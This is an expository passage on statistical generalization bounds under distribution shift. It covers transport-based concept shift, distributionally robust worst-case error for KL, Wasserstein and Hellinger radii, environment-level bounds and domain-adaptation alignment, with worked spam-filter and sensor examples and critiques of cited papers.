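A common definition of concept shift compares the source and target labels at each input and averages the difference over the target inputs. If some of those inputs never occur under the source distribution P, their source labels are undefined, so the average is arbitrary. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, avoid this by comparing labels at nearby inputs rather than at the same input.

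They pair source inputs with target inputs by minimizing the average distance between them plus β times an entropy penalty, which measures how far the pairing is from random. Call this minimum C_X. For each pair, they calculate the Wasserstein distance between its label distributions, and the average over all pairs, C_Y, is their measure of concept shift. If β is positive, the pairing is unique, so C_Y is well defined even if no input occurs under both P and Q. If the loss changes by at most L_X per unit of input and L_Y per unit of label, then

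|L_Q(w) − L_P(w)| ≤ L_X·C_X + L_Y·C_Y

The proof pairs whole examples, first by input and then by label, and applies the Lipschitz condition to each pair.

In the furnace example, the new sensor adds 0.01 degrees, so no reading occurs in both years, but each has an obvious match in the other year. In both years, 90% of readings are cold and 10% are hot. Suppose the chance of a fault stays at 1% when the furnace is cold but rises from 10% to 16% when it is hot. With a negligible entropy penalty, C_X is 0.01 and C_Y is 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006. If the model predicts the chance of a fault, its prediction changes by at most 0.1 per degree, and the loss is absolute error, then the shift gap is at most 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.006 = 0.007.

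To calculate C_Y, the company needs labels from the new conditions, because it can't tell from the readings alone that the fault rate for a hot furnace rose to 16%. Chen and Xia's estimators use labelled data from both distributions. With those labels, the company could also test its model directly, so the measure is more useful for explaining why performance changed, or for bounding many models at once.

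C_Y can also be positive when there is no concept shift in the usual sense. If the furnace runs twice as often but the fault rates stay at 1% and 10%, a tenth of the readings move from cold to hot. The two rates differ by 0.09, so C_Y is 0.009 even though the relation between temperature and faults is unchanged. A positive β can also make C_Y positive when P = Q, because the entropy penalty spreads the pairing over different inputs.

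## Guarantees when no data from the new conditions exist

Before the filter goes into use, the company has no mail from the new year, labeled or unlabeled, so it can't estimate the shift term and has to assume a limit on it. It can decide in advance which distributions Q might be and calculate the filter's worst loss over that set. If it has already seen enough environments, it can also treat the new year as a random draw from a population of them.

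The prescribed set usually contains every distribution within a stated radius of P. The guarantee holds simultaneously for all distributions in the set and doesn't cover any outside it. Choosing a model to minimize the worst loss over such a set is called distributionally robust optimization. *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zeng and Lam, 2021) describes an older use of these sets as confidence regions. In that use, the set surrounds the training sample, contains P with high probability, and shrinks as the sample grows. A set meant to cover deployment shift can't shrink in this way, because collecting more training data doesn't bring the deployment distribution any closer to P.

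### The exact worst case for a KL radius

Suppose the company assumes that D(Q‖P) ≤ r. For any t > 0, the Donsker–Varadhan formula with f = tℓ gives

t·L_Q(w) ≤ D(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(tℓ(w,Z))]

Replacing the divergence with r and dividing by t gives an upper limit for every Q in the set. The smallest of these limits is the exact worst case:

sup_{Q: D(Q‖P) ≤ r} L_Q(w) = inf_{t>0} (r + ln E_P[exp(tℓ(w,Z))])/t

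The right-hand side, called the dual formula, replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number and uses only the distribution of the loss under P. The two sides are equal because the Donsker–Varadhan formula is an equality for the distribution with density proportional to p(z)·exp(tℓ(w,z)). If t makes this distribution's divergence from P exactly r, the expected loss under it equals the right-hand side. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) treats this set of distributions as one case of a general theory for f-divergences, and *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) obtains the same exponential reweighting in a model of decisions under costly information.

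For a classifier with source error rate e and a loss of 0 or 1, the reweighting multiplies the density of every misclassified message by one factor and the density of every other message by another. The worst error rate is therefore the value q above e that solves

q·ln(q/e) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − e)) = r

With e = 0.05 and r = 0.1, the solution is 17.3%, about 3.5 times e, and the best t is 1.38. The general sub-Gaussian inequality gives 0.05 + √(0.1/2), or 27.4%. It is looser because it allows for a loss with variance 1/4, whereas a filter with a 5% error rate has a loss with variance 0.0475.

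| KL radius r (nats) | Exact worst error rate | Sub-Gaussian limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.4% | 12.1% |
| 0.1 | 17.3% | 27.4% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 75.7% |

The company doesn't know e exactly, but it can use an upper confidence limit instead, because the worst case increases with e. If the filter misclassifies 100 of 2,000 held-out source messages, its source error rate is at most 5.9% with 95% confidence. The worst case for r = 0.1 then rises from 17.3% to 18.9%.

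The order of P and Q in the divergence determines which shifts the set includes. A limit on D(Q‖P) rules out even a small amount of mail in a new language, whereas a limit on D(P‖Q) allows it. To find the worst case under a limit on D(P‖Q), the company swaps q and e in the equation, which gives 20.6% for the same 5% and 0.1 nats.

### A Wasserstein radius and the Lipschitz constant

If examples may move slightly, as when a sensor drifts, the Wasserstein distance is the more suitable measure. Its worst case also has a dual formula, which Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026) use in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*. For a radius ρ and a distance d between examples, the worst loss is

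inf_{λ≥0} { λρ + E_P[ sup_{z′} (ℓ(w,z′) − λ·d(Z,z′)) ] }

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of distance an example moves. Moving an example from Z to z′ raises the worst case only if the loss increases by more than the penalty for the move. If the loss is L-Lipschitz and λ = L, no move does this. The inner supremum is then ℓ(w,Z), and the formula gives the same Wasserstein bound as the pairing argument, L_Q(w) ≤ L_P(w) + L·ρ.

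That limit doesn't cover a loss that is always 0 or 1, because such a loss has no finite L. Suppose 1% of the messages are correctly classified but lie within 0.001 of the decision boundary. A radius of 0.00001 allows all of them to cross it, which adds one percentage point to the error rate.

The company can instead bound a substitute, such as the margin loss from the stability bound. It is 1 for a misclassified example and falls linearly to 0 as the score in favour of the correct label rises from 0 to a margin m, so it is never below the 0-or-1 loss. If the score changes by at most K per unit of input, the substitute changes by at most K/m, so

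(error rate under Q) ≤ (average substitute loss under P) + Kρ/m

With K = 2, m = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the last term is 0.04. If the filter misclassifies 5% of source mail and its average substitute loss is 8%, the limit is 8% + 4% = 12%. A wider margin reduces the last term but raises the substitute loss.

For a neural network, K has to be computed from the network's weights. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with network verification, which proves statements about a network's output for every input in a region. The crudest method multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. If three layers can stretch distances by factors of at most 2, 3 and 1.5, K is at most 9. This assumes that the units between layers use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and never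 increases a distance. The product is often far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

Verifiers can get a smaller constant by tracking the range of each unit's input. If that input lies between −1 and 3, a standard method replaces the ReLU function with a triangle that contains its graph. At an input of 0, the triangle allows any output up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. The resulting constant may be too large but is never too small. Exact methods avoid this overestimate, but their running time can grow exponentially with the number of units. Any constant holds only for the region it was computed on, so the company must assume that the new inputs stay inside that region.

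The radius has to cover labels as well as inputs. The main theorem of Gokavarapu and colleagues assumes covariate shift and limits only how far the inputs move, which isn't enough. Suppose the correct label is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, and a model always predicts 0. Every source input is −0.01 and every target input is 0.01. The inputs have moved by 0.02 and the model's output never changes, so the theorem gives a target error of zero, but the true target error is 100%. The proof wrongly uses one label distribution for two different inputs.

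The company can repair the bound by including labels in the distance and counting each changed label as a distance of m/K. The substitute loss then still changes by at most K/m per unit of distance. Changing the labels of 1% of the mail uses 0.01·m/K of the radius and adds 0.01 to the limit.

### Certificates that need only the model's outputs

A Lipschitz constant is hard to obtain for a large network, and a company that buys its filter may not have the weights. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a certificate that needs only the model's losses on held-out source data. It measures the radius with a Hellinger distance H between 0 and 1. H² is half the squared Hellinger distance in the earlier table of measures.

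For an error rate, the certificate has a simple geometric form. Represent P by a unit vector with coordinates √e and √(1 − e), where e is the source error rate, and represent Q in the same way. The angle θ between the two vectors satisfies cos θ ≥ 1 − H². If the source vector makes an angle α with the axis for zero error, then e = sin²α, and the target error rate is at most sin²(α + θ). Expanding this for a radius ρ gives the formula of Weber and colleagues:

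e + 2(1 − ρ²)·√(ρ²(2 − ρ²))·√(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)·(1 − 2e)

With e = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the three terms are 0.050, 0.061 and 0.018, so the worst error rate is 12.9%. The general Hellinger limit, which does not adjust for how rarely the filter is wrong, gives 19.1% for the same shift. The formula applies while ρ² ≤ 1 − √e, which for this filter means a radius of up to 0.88. At larger radii, the set includes distributions on which every prediction is wrong.

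For other bounded losses, the certificate uses the mean and variance of the loss under P. If two models have the same mean loss under P, the one with the smaller variance gets the better certificate. Weber and colleagues also bound the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. The AUC compares two examples at a time, so if each class may shift by 0.1, the radius for the pair is 0.141.

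They computed certificates at 99% confidence for image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and for language models on Yelp reviews and the SNLI dataset of sentence pairs. The ImageNet model was EfficientNet-B7, and they describe its certificate as the first non-vacuous one for such a problem. They then generated 100,000 random shifts in the class proportions of CIFAR-10 and Yelp, some of which removed classes or added unseen ones. The certified limits held but were clearly above the observed losses. Random shifts rarely come close to the worst case, and the certificate also covers many changes other than class proportions.

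The certificate was much tighter in a test with coloured digits. Colour identified the class perfectly in the training images and was reversed in the test images. Weber and colleagues mixed the two sets, with a share γ of training images. A model that relies entirely on colour has an error rate of 1 − γ on the mixture. The mixture's squared Hellinger distance from the training data is 1 − √γ, and with e = 0 the formula also gives 1 − γ. This shows that the bound can be reached, but few models get every new example wrong.

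In a synthetic comparison, two certificates based on Wasserstein distance became looser as the network grew, and one of them quickly became vacuous as the shift increased. The Hellinger certificate hardly changed with the size of the network, but it loosens when many features shift. If 100 independent normal features each move by a fifth of a standard deviation, H is 0.63, and a source error rate of 5% gives a limit of 83%. For the sensor that adds 0.01 degrees, H is 1 and the certificate gives no limit.

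Later work combines two radii, much as an intermediate distribution combined transport with density ratios. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, allow the training sample to move by a Wasserstein distance ε and then add a KL radius γ for sampling error. Their theorem states that the loss under P is below the worst case, for every model at once, with probability at least

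1 − e^(−γn)·(4/δ)^M

where δ is ε divided by one more than the largest distance between two examples, and M is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the data space. A second theorem covers deployment data in which every input has moved by up to a fixed distance.

For a single feature between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, M is 10. With 10,000 examples, a KL radius of 0.0047 nats is enough for 95% confidence. With ten such features and distance measured by the largest difference in any feature, M is 10¹⁰, and the radius must exceed four million nats. The authors reply that real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and cite an estimate of about 13 for handwritten digits. Even 13 directions would need about 10¹³ balls at this resolution.

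### Where the radius comes from

None of these formulas helps the company choose a radius, and source data can't show that Q lies within it. In practice, the radius has to come from a physical limit, past shifts or a specification.

Physical limits can usefully bound the shift that instruments cause. If a manufacturer guarantees that a furnace sensor stays accurate to within 0.01 degrees, the sensor can add at most 0.01 to the Wasserstein distance. The guarantee doesn't cover changes in how the furnace is used. In the earlier example, running it twice as often moved the distribution of readings by about 10 degrees. The furnace's temperature range limits any shift to 100 degrees, but that bound is too loose to be useful for a loss that can change by 1 per degree.

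A company with records from several years can measure the shift from each year to the next and take the largest. If the next shift and the k earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely, the next shift exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/(k + 1). With five past shifts this probability is at most 17%, and 95% confidence requires 19 past shifts. The company also needs upper limits on the past distances, and samples can't provide these for the KL divergence without further assumptions. If the old mail has labels, recording how much a filter's error rate changed each year is simpler.

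A specification states the radius as a condition of use, much as aviation requirements state the conditions in which a system may operate. The supplier promises an error rate for every distribution Q within the radius, and the customer must keep the deployment within it. Even if the promise is sound, few customers could tell whether the distribution of their mail will stay within 0.1 nats of the supplier's.

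A specification in familiar quantities is easier to check and can give a much lower limit. If the Spanish share grows from 5% to 25%, D(Q‖P) is 0.225 nats. For the filter with a source error rate of 3.4%, this shift raises the error rate to 9%, but the worst case at that radius is 21.1%. The worst case is higher because the radius also admits every other shift of the same size, including one that makes all the misclassified mail more common. A specification that allows a Spanish share of up to 25% and no other change gives a limit of 9%, but that guarantee fails if anything else changes.

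The guarantee then rests largely on an arbitrary number, r. In the table of KL radii, the limit on the same filter's error rate ranges from 8.4% to 55.6%, depending only on r. The company can make its choice of r more transparent by working backwards from the error rate it can tolerate. For example, a filter with a source error rate of 5% stays below 10% for every Q within 0.0207 nats of P. Doubling the Spanish share from 5% to 10% produces a divergence of that size. A reader can judge whether such a change is likely, but the calculation provides no evidence about its likelihood.

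### Robust training compared with ordinary training

If the company has settled on a radius, it can also use that radius in training, by choosing the model with the smallest worst-case loss. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with ordinary training and with a newer method, robust satisficing. Among the models whose average training loss is within ε of the minimum, robust satisficing selects the one whose loss grows most slowly as the distribution moves away from the sample.

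They bound the excess risk under Q. For a loss that is L-Lipschitz in the example for every available model, the terms that depend on the method are:

| Method | Effect of the shift | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | L·W₁(P,Q) | none |
| Robust training with radius r | L·max(0, W₁(P,Q) − r) | Λ_r |
| Robust satisficing | k·W₁(P,Q) | ε |

Here Λ_r is the largest possible increase in the loss of the best source model w_P within the radius, and k ≤ L is the growth rate that satisficing achieves. All three bounds also include the difference between the lowest possible losses under P and Q, and a sampling error that falls as 1/√n.

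The table compares upper bounds, so a smaller value for robust training does not imply a smaller loss. Suppose L = 1, W₁(P,Q) = 0.2, and the loss of w_P rises by at most 0.3 per unit of distance. With r = 0.2, the terms for robust training add up to 0.06, compared with 0.2 for ordinary training. But with unlimited data, ordinary training would return w_P itself, whose loss also rises by at most 0.06. The bound for ordinary training is larger only because it uses the sensitivity of the most sensitive model in the class. If w_P is that sensitive, Λ_r can reach L·r, and then robust training does not improve even the bound.

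In an example from the paper, the model is a number w between 0 and 1, the data are numbers z, and the loss is |1 − wz|. Under P, z is always 1. Ordinary training gives w = 1, and so does robust training with any radius below 1. Satisficing with ε = 0.05 gives w = 0.95. If z rises to 1.2, the loss is 0.20 for w = 1 and 0.14 for w = 0.95. If z falls to 0.8, the losses are 0.20 and 0.24. With no shift, they are 0 and 0.05.

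Satisficing therefore helps here only if the shift is in a favourable direction. This fits the general conclusion of Li and colleagues, whose bounds favour robust training when the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't. When the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated, satisficing can do better. They also compared the two methods for placing stock across a network before demand rises. Satisficing had lower total costs when early orders were cheap and the rise was greatly underestimated. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and robust training was cheaper once the rise was overestimated.

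Robust training can also make the cost estimated during training less likely to understate the cost on new data. Villuendas and colleagues tested this on a traffic-routing problem and on choosing a low-cost network that connects a set of points. Costs on new test data tended to exceed the training estimate after ordinary training but fall below it after robust training.

### Environments drawn from one population

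A radius is unnecessary if the new environment comes from the same population as earlier ones. Suppose a supplier has tested one filter in N client organizations that played no part in its training, and treats these and all future clients as independent draws from one population. The filter's error rate varies between clients because each has its own mail distribution. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to clients instead of messages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error rate over the population exceeds the observed average by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

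For 20 clients and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.27. It is the same whether the supplier tests ten messages per client or a million, because more messages only make the 20 error rates more precise. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 600 clients.

With only 20 clients, a tighter inequality can't improve the limit much. Suppose the filter fails completely for a type of client that makes up 13.9% of the population, and makes no mistakes for the others. A sample of 20 misses that type with probability 0.861²⁰, or 5%. So even if the filter makes no mistakes on the sample, no method that is valid for every population can give a limit below 13.9% at 95% confidence.

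The margin also applies to the population average, not to the next client. By the same ranking argument as for past shifts, the next client's error rate has at most a 1/21 chance, or 4.8%, of exceeding the highest of the 20 true rates. Testing many messages per client does help here, because the supplier needs accurate error rates to know which is highest.

Both results require the environments to be independent, or at least exchangeable. Twenty branches of one bank may behave more like one client than 20. Spammers who study a spam filter make future mail different from anything in the population.

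This approach suits robotics, because a robot trained in some rooms has to work in others. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) treat each environment as one training example, bound the expected cost of a randomized control policy in new environments, and train the policy to minimize that bound. They report simulations of obstacle avoidance and of grasping with a neural network, and they also flew a small drone through different obstacle courses.

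The precision again depends on the number of environments. With environments in place of examples, the earlier PAC-Bayes bound gives a margin of 0.45 for 20 environments at 95% confidence, even when the posterior equals the prior. With 1,000 environments and a divergence of 10 nats from the prior, the margin is 0.10. A simulator can easily supply thousands of environments, but the guarantee then covers only environments drawn from the simulator, and real rooms may differ from those.

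The same structure appears in meta-learning, which uses data from many tasks to learn settings that help with a new one. For example, training on each task might pull the model towards a common starting point that the earlier tasks determine. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, bound the average gap between the loss on a new task and the loss on N earlier tasks with m examples each:

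√(2σ²·I(U;all data)/N) + E[√(2σ_T²·I(W;task data)/m)]

U denotes the learned settings and W the model for a single task T. σ and σ_T describe how much the loss fluctuates between tasks and within task T. More examples per task reduce the second term, while the first depends on the number of tasks. If each task has separate training and test data, only the first term remains. When selecting one of 16 settings using 20 tasks and a loss between 0 and 1, the first term is at most √(0.5 × 2.77/20), or 0.26.

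If future tasks come from a different population, the bound needs a term for that shift. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) adds the KL divergence between the whole training collection and a collection of target tasks, divided by the total number of examples. Dividing by that number is a mistake when the tasks are random, because the examples within a task aren't independent.

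Suppose the loss is always 1 on hard tasks and 0 on all others, and that half of the training tasks but only a quarter of the target tasks are hard. The average losses then differ by 0.25, however many examples each task has. The divergence is 0.144 nats per task, so with 100 examples per task Liu's formula gives √(0.5 × 0.144/100), or 0.027, which is smaller than the actual difference. The total variation distance between the two populations of tasks is a valid bound. It is 0.25 here, and adding tasks or examples would not reduce it.

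Liu extends the analysis to agents that act over many steps, where the divergence splits into changes in the starting state, in the effects of actions and in the rewards. Small changes accumulate, so 100 steps that each contribute 0.001 nats give a total of 0.1 nats. For a fixed policy whose total reward lies between 0 and 10, the KL inequality then limits the change in expected total reward to about 2.2.

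### The cost of an unknown future regime

Sometimes the company knows every condition it might meet but not how often each will occur. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a single-author preprint, studies this case with two regimes, calm and crisis, that follow each other at random. If crises make up a share π of the training data and a share π′ of the deployment data, then

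shift gap = (π′ − π)·(error rate in a crisis − error rate in calm)

The mail example has the same form, with Spanish mail in place of the crisis. The gap is zero if the share of Spanish mail is the same in training and deployment, or if the filter does equally well on Spanish mail and other mail.

A certificate issued in advance has to cover every share that might occur. If the company knows only that the Spanish share will be between 0 and 40%, it can't promise an error rate below 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 2%, or 13.2%. If the share then stays at 5%, the filter's error rate is 3.4%, so the guarantee is 9.8 percentage points higher than it would have been had the company known the share in advance. Poudel proves a similar result in which this gap is the mismatch in shares, less an allowance for sampling error, multiplied by disc₂ between the regimes. Because disc₂ describes the whole class of models,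 that result applies to a certificate for the class. The gap can be smaller for a certificate that covers one filter with known error rates in both regimes.

If the training data contain no crisis, the two-world argument shows that some worst-case excess risk is unavoidable. Poudel puts it at π′·disc₂, however much calm data the learner has. Half that value is a safer general claim, because a learner can guess at random on the inputs whose labels differ between the two worlds.

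Long-lasting regimes also make the sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose a calm day has a 1% chance of being followed by a crisis, and a crisis day has a 5% chance of being followed by calm. Poudel's formula guarantees only that 2,000 days of data, about eight years of trading, are worth at least 10 independent observations. With 10 observations, the sampling term in his bound is 1.26 at 95% confidence, which is enough on its own to make the bound vacuous.

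He tested the theory on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. He trained five types of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then evaluated them on the following two years. Over 84 such windows, the predicted penalty had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of the actual gap when he calculated the penalty from the crisis share that later occurred. When he calculated it from the training data alone, the correlation was 0.084, and its confidence interval included zero.

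The 0.729 is weaker support for the theory than it appears, because the penalty and the gap both contain the difference between the two crisis shares and would be correlated for that reason alone. A classifier could also be expected to separate crisis days from calm ones almost perfectly, as it did, because Poudel defined the regimes partly by recent volatility, which was one of the classifier's inputs. No such overlap explains the 0.084. Eight years of data contained too few changes of regime to predict how much of the next two years would be a crisis.

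## Training to lower the bound, and what experiments found

A bound on the target gap is a sum of terms, and several training methods try to make some of those terms smaller. If one of these methods raises accuracy on target data, that does not by itself confirm the bound. Whether a bound holds, whether it ranks models correctly, and whether training that lowers it also lowers the error are separate questions.

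Suppose three filters have upper bounds of 60%, 50% and 40% on their error rates, and true error rates of 10%, 12% and 14%. Every bound holds, but the filters with lower bounds have higher error rates, so a company that switched from the first filter to the third to lower the bound would get more errors. A method can also lower the error for reasons unrelated to the bound that inspired it.

### Reducing dependence on the source sample

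Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, study a company with n labelled examples from P and m unlabelled inputs from Q. For a σ-sub-Gaussian loss, they prove that

|E[L_Q(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ (1/(nm))·Σⱼ Σᵢ E_x[√(2σ²·I_x(W;Zᵢ))] + √(2σ²·D(P‖Q))

Here I_x(W;Zᵢ) is the mutual information between the model and source example i when target input j equals x, and E_x averages over x.

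The unlabelled inputs enter the first term only through this conditioning, which rarely makes the bound smaller. Since source and target examples are independent, the chain rule gives I(W;Zᵢ | X′ⱼ) = I(W;Zᵢ) + I(Zᵢ;X′ⱼ | W), so conditioning never reduces the average information. The earlier bound of Wu and colleagues uses only I(W;Zᵢ), and it also covers algorithms that use unlabelled target inputs, because those inputs are treated as part of the algorithm's randomness. The conditional bound can still have a smaller dependence term if the model depends on the source example for only a few values of x, because it takes the square root before averaging over x.

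The first training method penalizes long gradients. For gradient descent with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s and step size η, Wang and Mao replace the first term with

√((σ²/n)·Σ_t (η²/s²)·E‖G_t − E[G_t]‖²)

where G_t is the gradient at step t and the inner average runs over the labelled examples that the step might use. A short gradient can't be far from its average, so penalizing its length limits the whole sum. With a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 examples, 1,000 steps, η = s and an average squared deviation of 1, the term is 0.158. Halving the deviations reduces it to 0.079. For the growing share of Spanish mail, the shift term adds 0.268 in either case.

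The second method limits how much the model memorizes labels. Training a classifier usually means minimizing the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Wang and Mao point out that a large network can lower this loss by storing the training labels in its weights instead of learning features that predict them. To discourage this, they train a second classifier without the true labels and penalize the squared distance between the two sets of weights. Weights that can be predicted without the labels contain little information about them.

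The penalty follows the theory only loosely. The second classifier is trained on pseudo-labels, which are the first classifier's predictions, and the first classifier was trained on the true labels. Some label information therefore reaches both classifiers, and the distance between them no longer limits that information.

### Making source and target features look alike

Neither penalty aims at the shift term. To reduce that term, a company can change the features its model uses. Write T = h(X) for the features that a network computes from an input X. If the loss depends on X only through T, the bound needs only the divergence between the distributions of features and labels:

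D(Q_{T,Y}‖P_{T,Y}) = D(Q_T‖P_T) + E_Q[D(Q(y | T)‖P(y | T))]

Unlabelled inputs are enough to make the first part small, but they reveal nothing about the second.

Suppose that, in both years, 60% of Spanish mail and 20% of other mail is spam, and ignore everything except language and label. The divergence D(Q‖P) between the two years is 0.225 nats. Features that leave out the language have the same distribution in both years, so the first part of the divergence is zero. The second part is 0.017 nats, because the share of spam given those features rises from 22% to 30%. Alignment therefore helps, lowering the bound on the shift gap from 0.335 to 0.093, but a company that looked only at the features would wrongly conclude that the bound was zero.

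Pseudo-labeling the target inputs doesn't fill this gap. Wang and Mao note that if the model gives zero probability to a label that occurs, the label part of the divergence is infinite, even when the features match perfectly.

Many methods align features with a critic, a function trained to tell source from target while the network learns features that defeat it. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) derives such methods from the variational formula for f-divergences,

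D_f(P‖Q) = sup_c {E_P[c] − E_Q[f*(c)]}

where c is the critic and f*(u) = sup_x (xu − f(x)). The framework covers several divergences, and the paper reports large-scale experiments in which more than one of them reduced the discrepancy between domains. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) presents an improved framework of this kind. Any single critic gives only a lower limit on the divergence, so a low value after training doesn't certify a small shift.

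Even perfect alignment can fail, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show with their counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. One input feature is enough to see how this happens:

- Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 below it.
- Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 above it.

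A classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, is correct on both distributions. If the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are uniform between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But the features with label 1 lie above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target. For example, the source input −0.2, with label 1, and the target input 1.8, with label 0, both become 0.8. A classifier that uses these features and makes no source errors is therefore wrong on every target input.

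Alignment has raised the joint error λ from 0 to 1. Before it, a single classifier could have zero error on both distributions, but now every classifier's source and target error rates add up to 1. Had the network instead mapped each target input x to 2 − x, the features would also have matched, and the target error would have been zero. The company can't use its data to distinguish these two alignments.

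Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the joint error that applies when the label proportions differ. For perfectly aligned features and a source error of zero, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives the result as

L_Q(w) ≥ ½·JS(P_Y,Q_Y)

where P_Y and Q_Y are the label distributions. If the spam share falls from 50% to 20%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.073 in bits, so the target error is at least 3.7%.

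A direct count gives a much higher limit. The features have the same distribution in both years, so the filter marks the same share of mail as spam in both. If it makes no source errors, that share is 50%. Only 20% of the new mail is spam, so the filter must misclassify at least 30% of the new mail. In general, the source and target error rates of a model with aligned features add up to at least the total variation distance between the label distributions. If the company knew the new spam share, it could reweight the source mail to match before aligning the features. In the counterexample, half the labels are 1 under both distributions, so both of these lower limits are zero even though the target error is 100%.

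### Results on digit images

Wang and Mao tested their penalties on images of digits. In RotatedMNIST, the source contains upright handwritten digits, and the five targets contain digits rotated by 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees respectively. The Digits benchmark has three tasks, each of which transfers between two of the digit collections MNIST, USPS and SVHN. The table gives the average accuracy on target data over three runs.

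| Training method | RotatedMNIST | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 58.4% | 64.6% |
| Source data only, gradient penalty | 61.2% | 77.5% |
| Domain-adversarial alignment | 61.3% | 84.3% |
| KL alignment | 86.4% | 96.0% |
| KL alignment, label-information penalty | 89.6% | 96.5% |
| KL alignment, gradient penalty | 91.2% | 96.8% |

The largest gains come from KL alignment, an earlier method by Nguyen and colleagues that penalizes the KL divergence between source and target features. The new penalties add three to five points on RotatedMNIST and less than one on Digits. Most of the gradient penalty's gain on RotatedMNIST comes from the largest rotations. At 60 degrees, the penalty raises KL alignment's accuracy from 75.5% to 88.0%, but the 88.0% has an error bar of 8.1 points. At 30 degrees, accuracy falls from 97.1% to 96.9%.

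Alignment doesn't always help. At 75 degrees, domain-adversarial training reaches 19.0% accuracy, while training on source data alone reaches 22.3%. Domain-adversarial training also does worse at 60 degrees. At these angles, the network could easily match a rotated digit with the wrong class, although the experiment doesn't show that this caused the lower accuracy.

The gradient penalty improves accuracy on rotated digits by more than its bound can explain. For a model trained on upright digits, the penalty raises accuracy after a 45-degree rotation from 53.9% to 62.0%, a gain of 8.1 points. A lower error on fresh upright digits could account for at most 2.5 of those points, because without the penalty the model already classifies 97.5% of digits correctly after a 15-degree rotation, and it presumably does at least as well on upright ones. At least 5.6 points must come from a smaller shift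 gap. The penalty was supposed to reduce the learning gap, and the bound gives no reason for it to reduce the shift gap too.

The comparison is also limited because Wang and Mao copied the results for the older methods from the earlier paper and followed its settings, instead of rerunning every method. Another limit is that they selected models by their accuracy on labelled target validation data. A company with only unlabelled target inputs couldn't do this, so it might get lower accuracy from the same methods.

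### Changing the weight of each loss

A company with some labelled target data can also adjust how much each example counts. Wu and colleagues developed a boosting algorithm, InfoBoost, from their bound for mixed source and target data. It trains a sequence of simple models and uses information measures to reweight the source and target examples as it goes. Giving target data more weight lowers the divergence term in the bound, but relying on only a few examples raises the dependence term.

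Wu and colleagues report that InfoBoost outperformed the leading methods in most of their tests on real datasets. This supports adaptive weighting, but other weights might have worked equally well. One could test whether the bound helps in choosing weights by running the same algorithm with weights chosen by cross-validation and comparing the errors.

A different problem arises when the training data contain outliers that won't occur in deployment. P is then the contaminated distribution and Q the clean one. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, analyse training with a tilted loss,

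(1/γ)·ln((1/n)·Σᵢ exp(γ·ℓ(w,Zᵢ)))

with γ below zero. This gives large losses less influence. If nine examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 100, the ordinary average is 10.9, but the tilted loss with γ = −1 is only 1.1.

Tilting also makes a total variation bound possible for unbounded losses. A small share of outliers can change the ordinary average by any amount. But exp(γℓ) always lies between 0 and 1, so its average changes by at most TV(P,Q). If the average loss is at most κ under both distributions, the average of exp(γℓ) is at least e^(−|γ|κ), by Jensen's inequality. Taking the logarithm and dividing by |γ| then shows that the shift changes the tilted loss by at most

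TV(P,Q)·e^(|γ|κ)/|γ|

Aminian and colleagues prove a more general limit that allows different constants for P and Q.

The tilted loss is lower than the ordinary average loss, and this bias adds another term to the bound. If the average squared loss under Q is at most κ², the bias is at most |γ|κ². With κ = 1, a total variation distance of 0.01 and unlimited data, the two terms add up to 1.02 at γ = −0.01, 0.21 at γ = −0.1 and 1.03 at γ = −1, so a moderate tilt gives the smallest bound.

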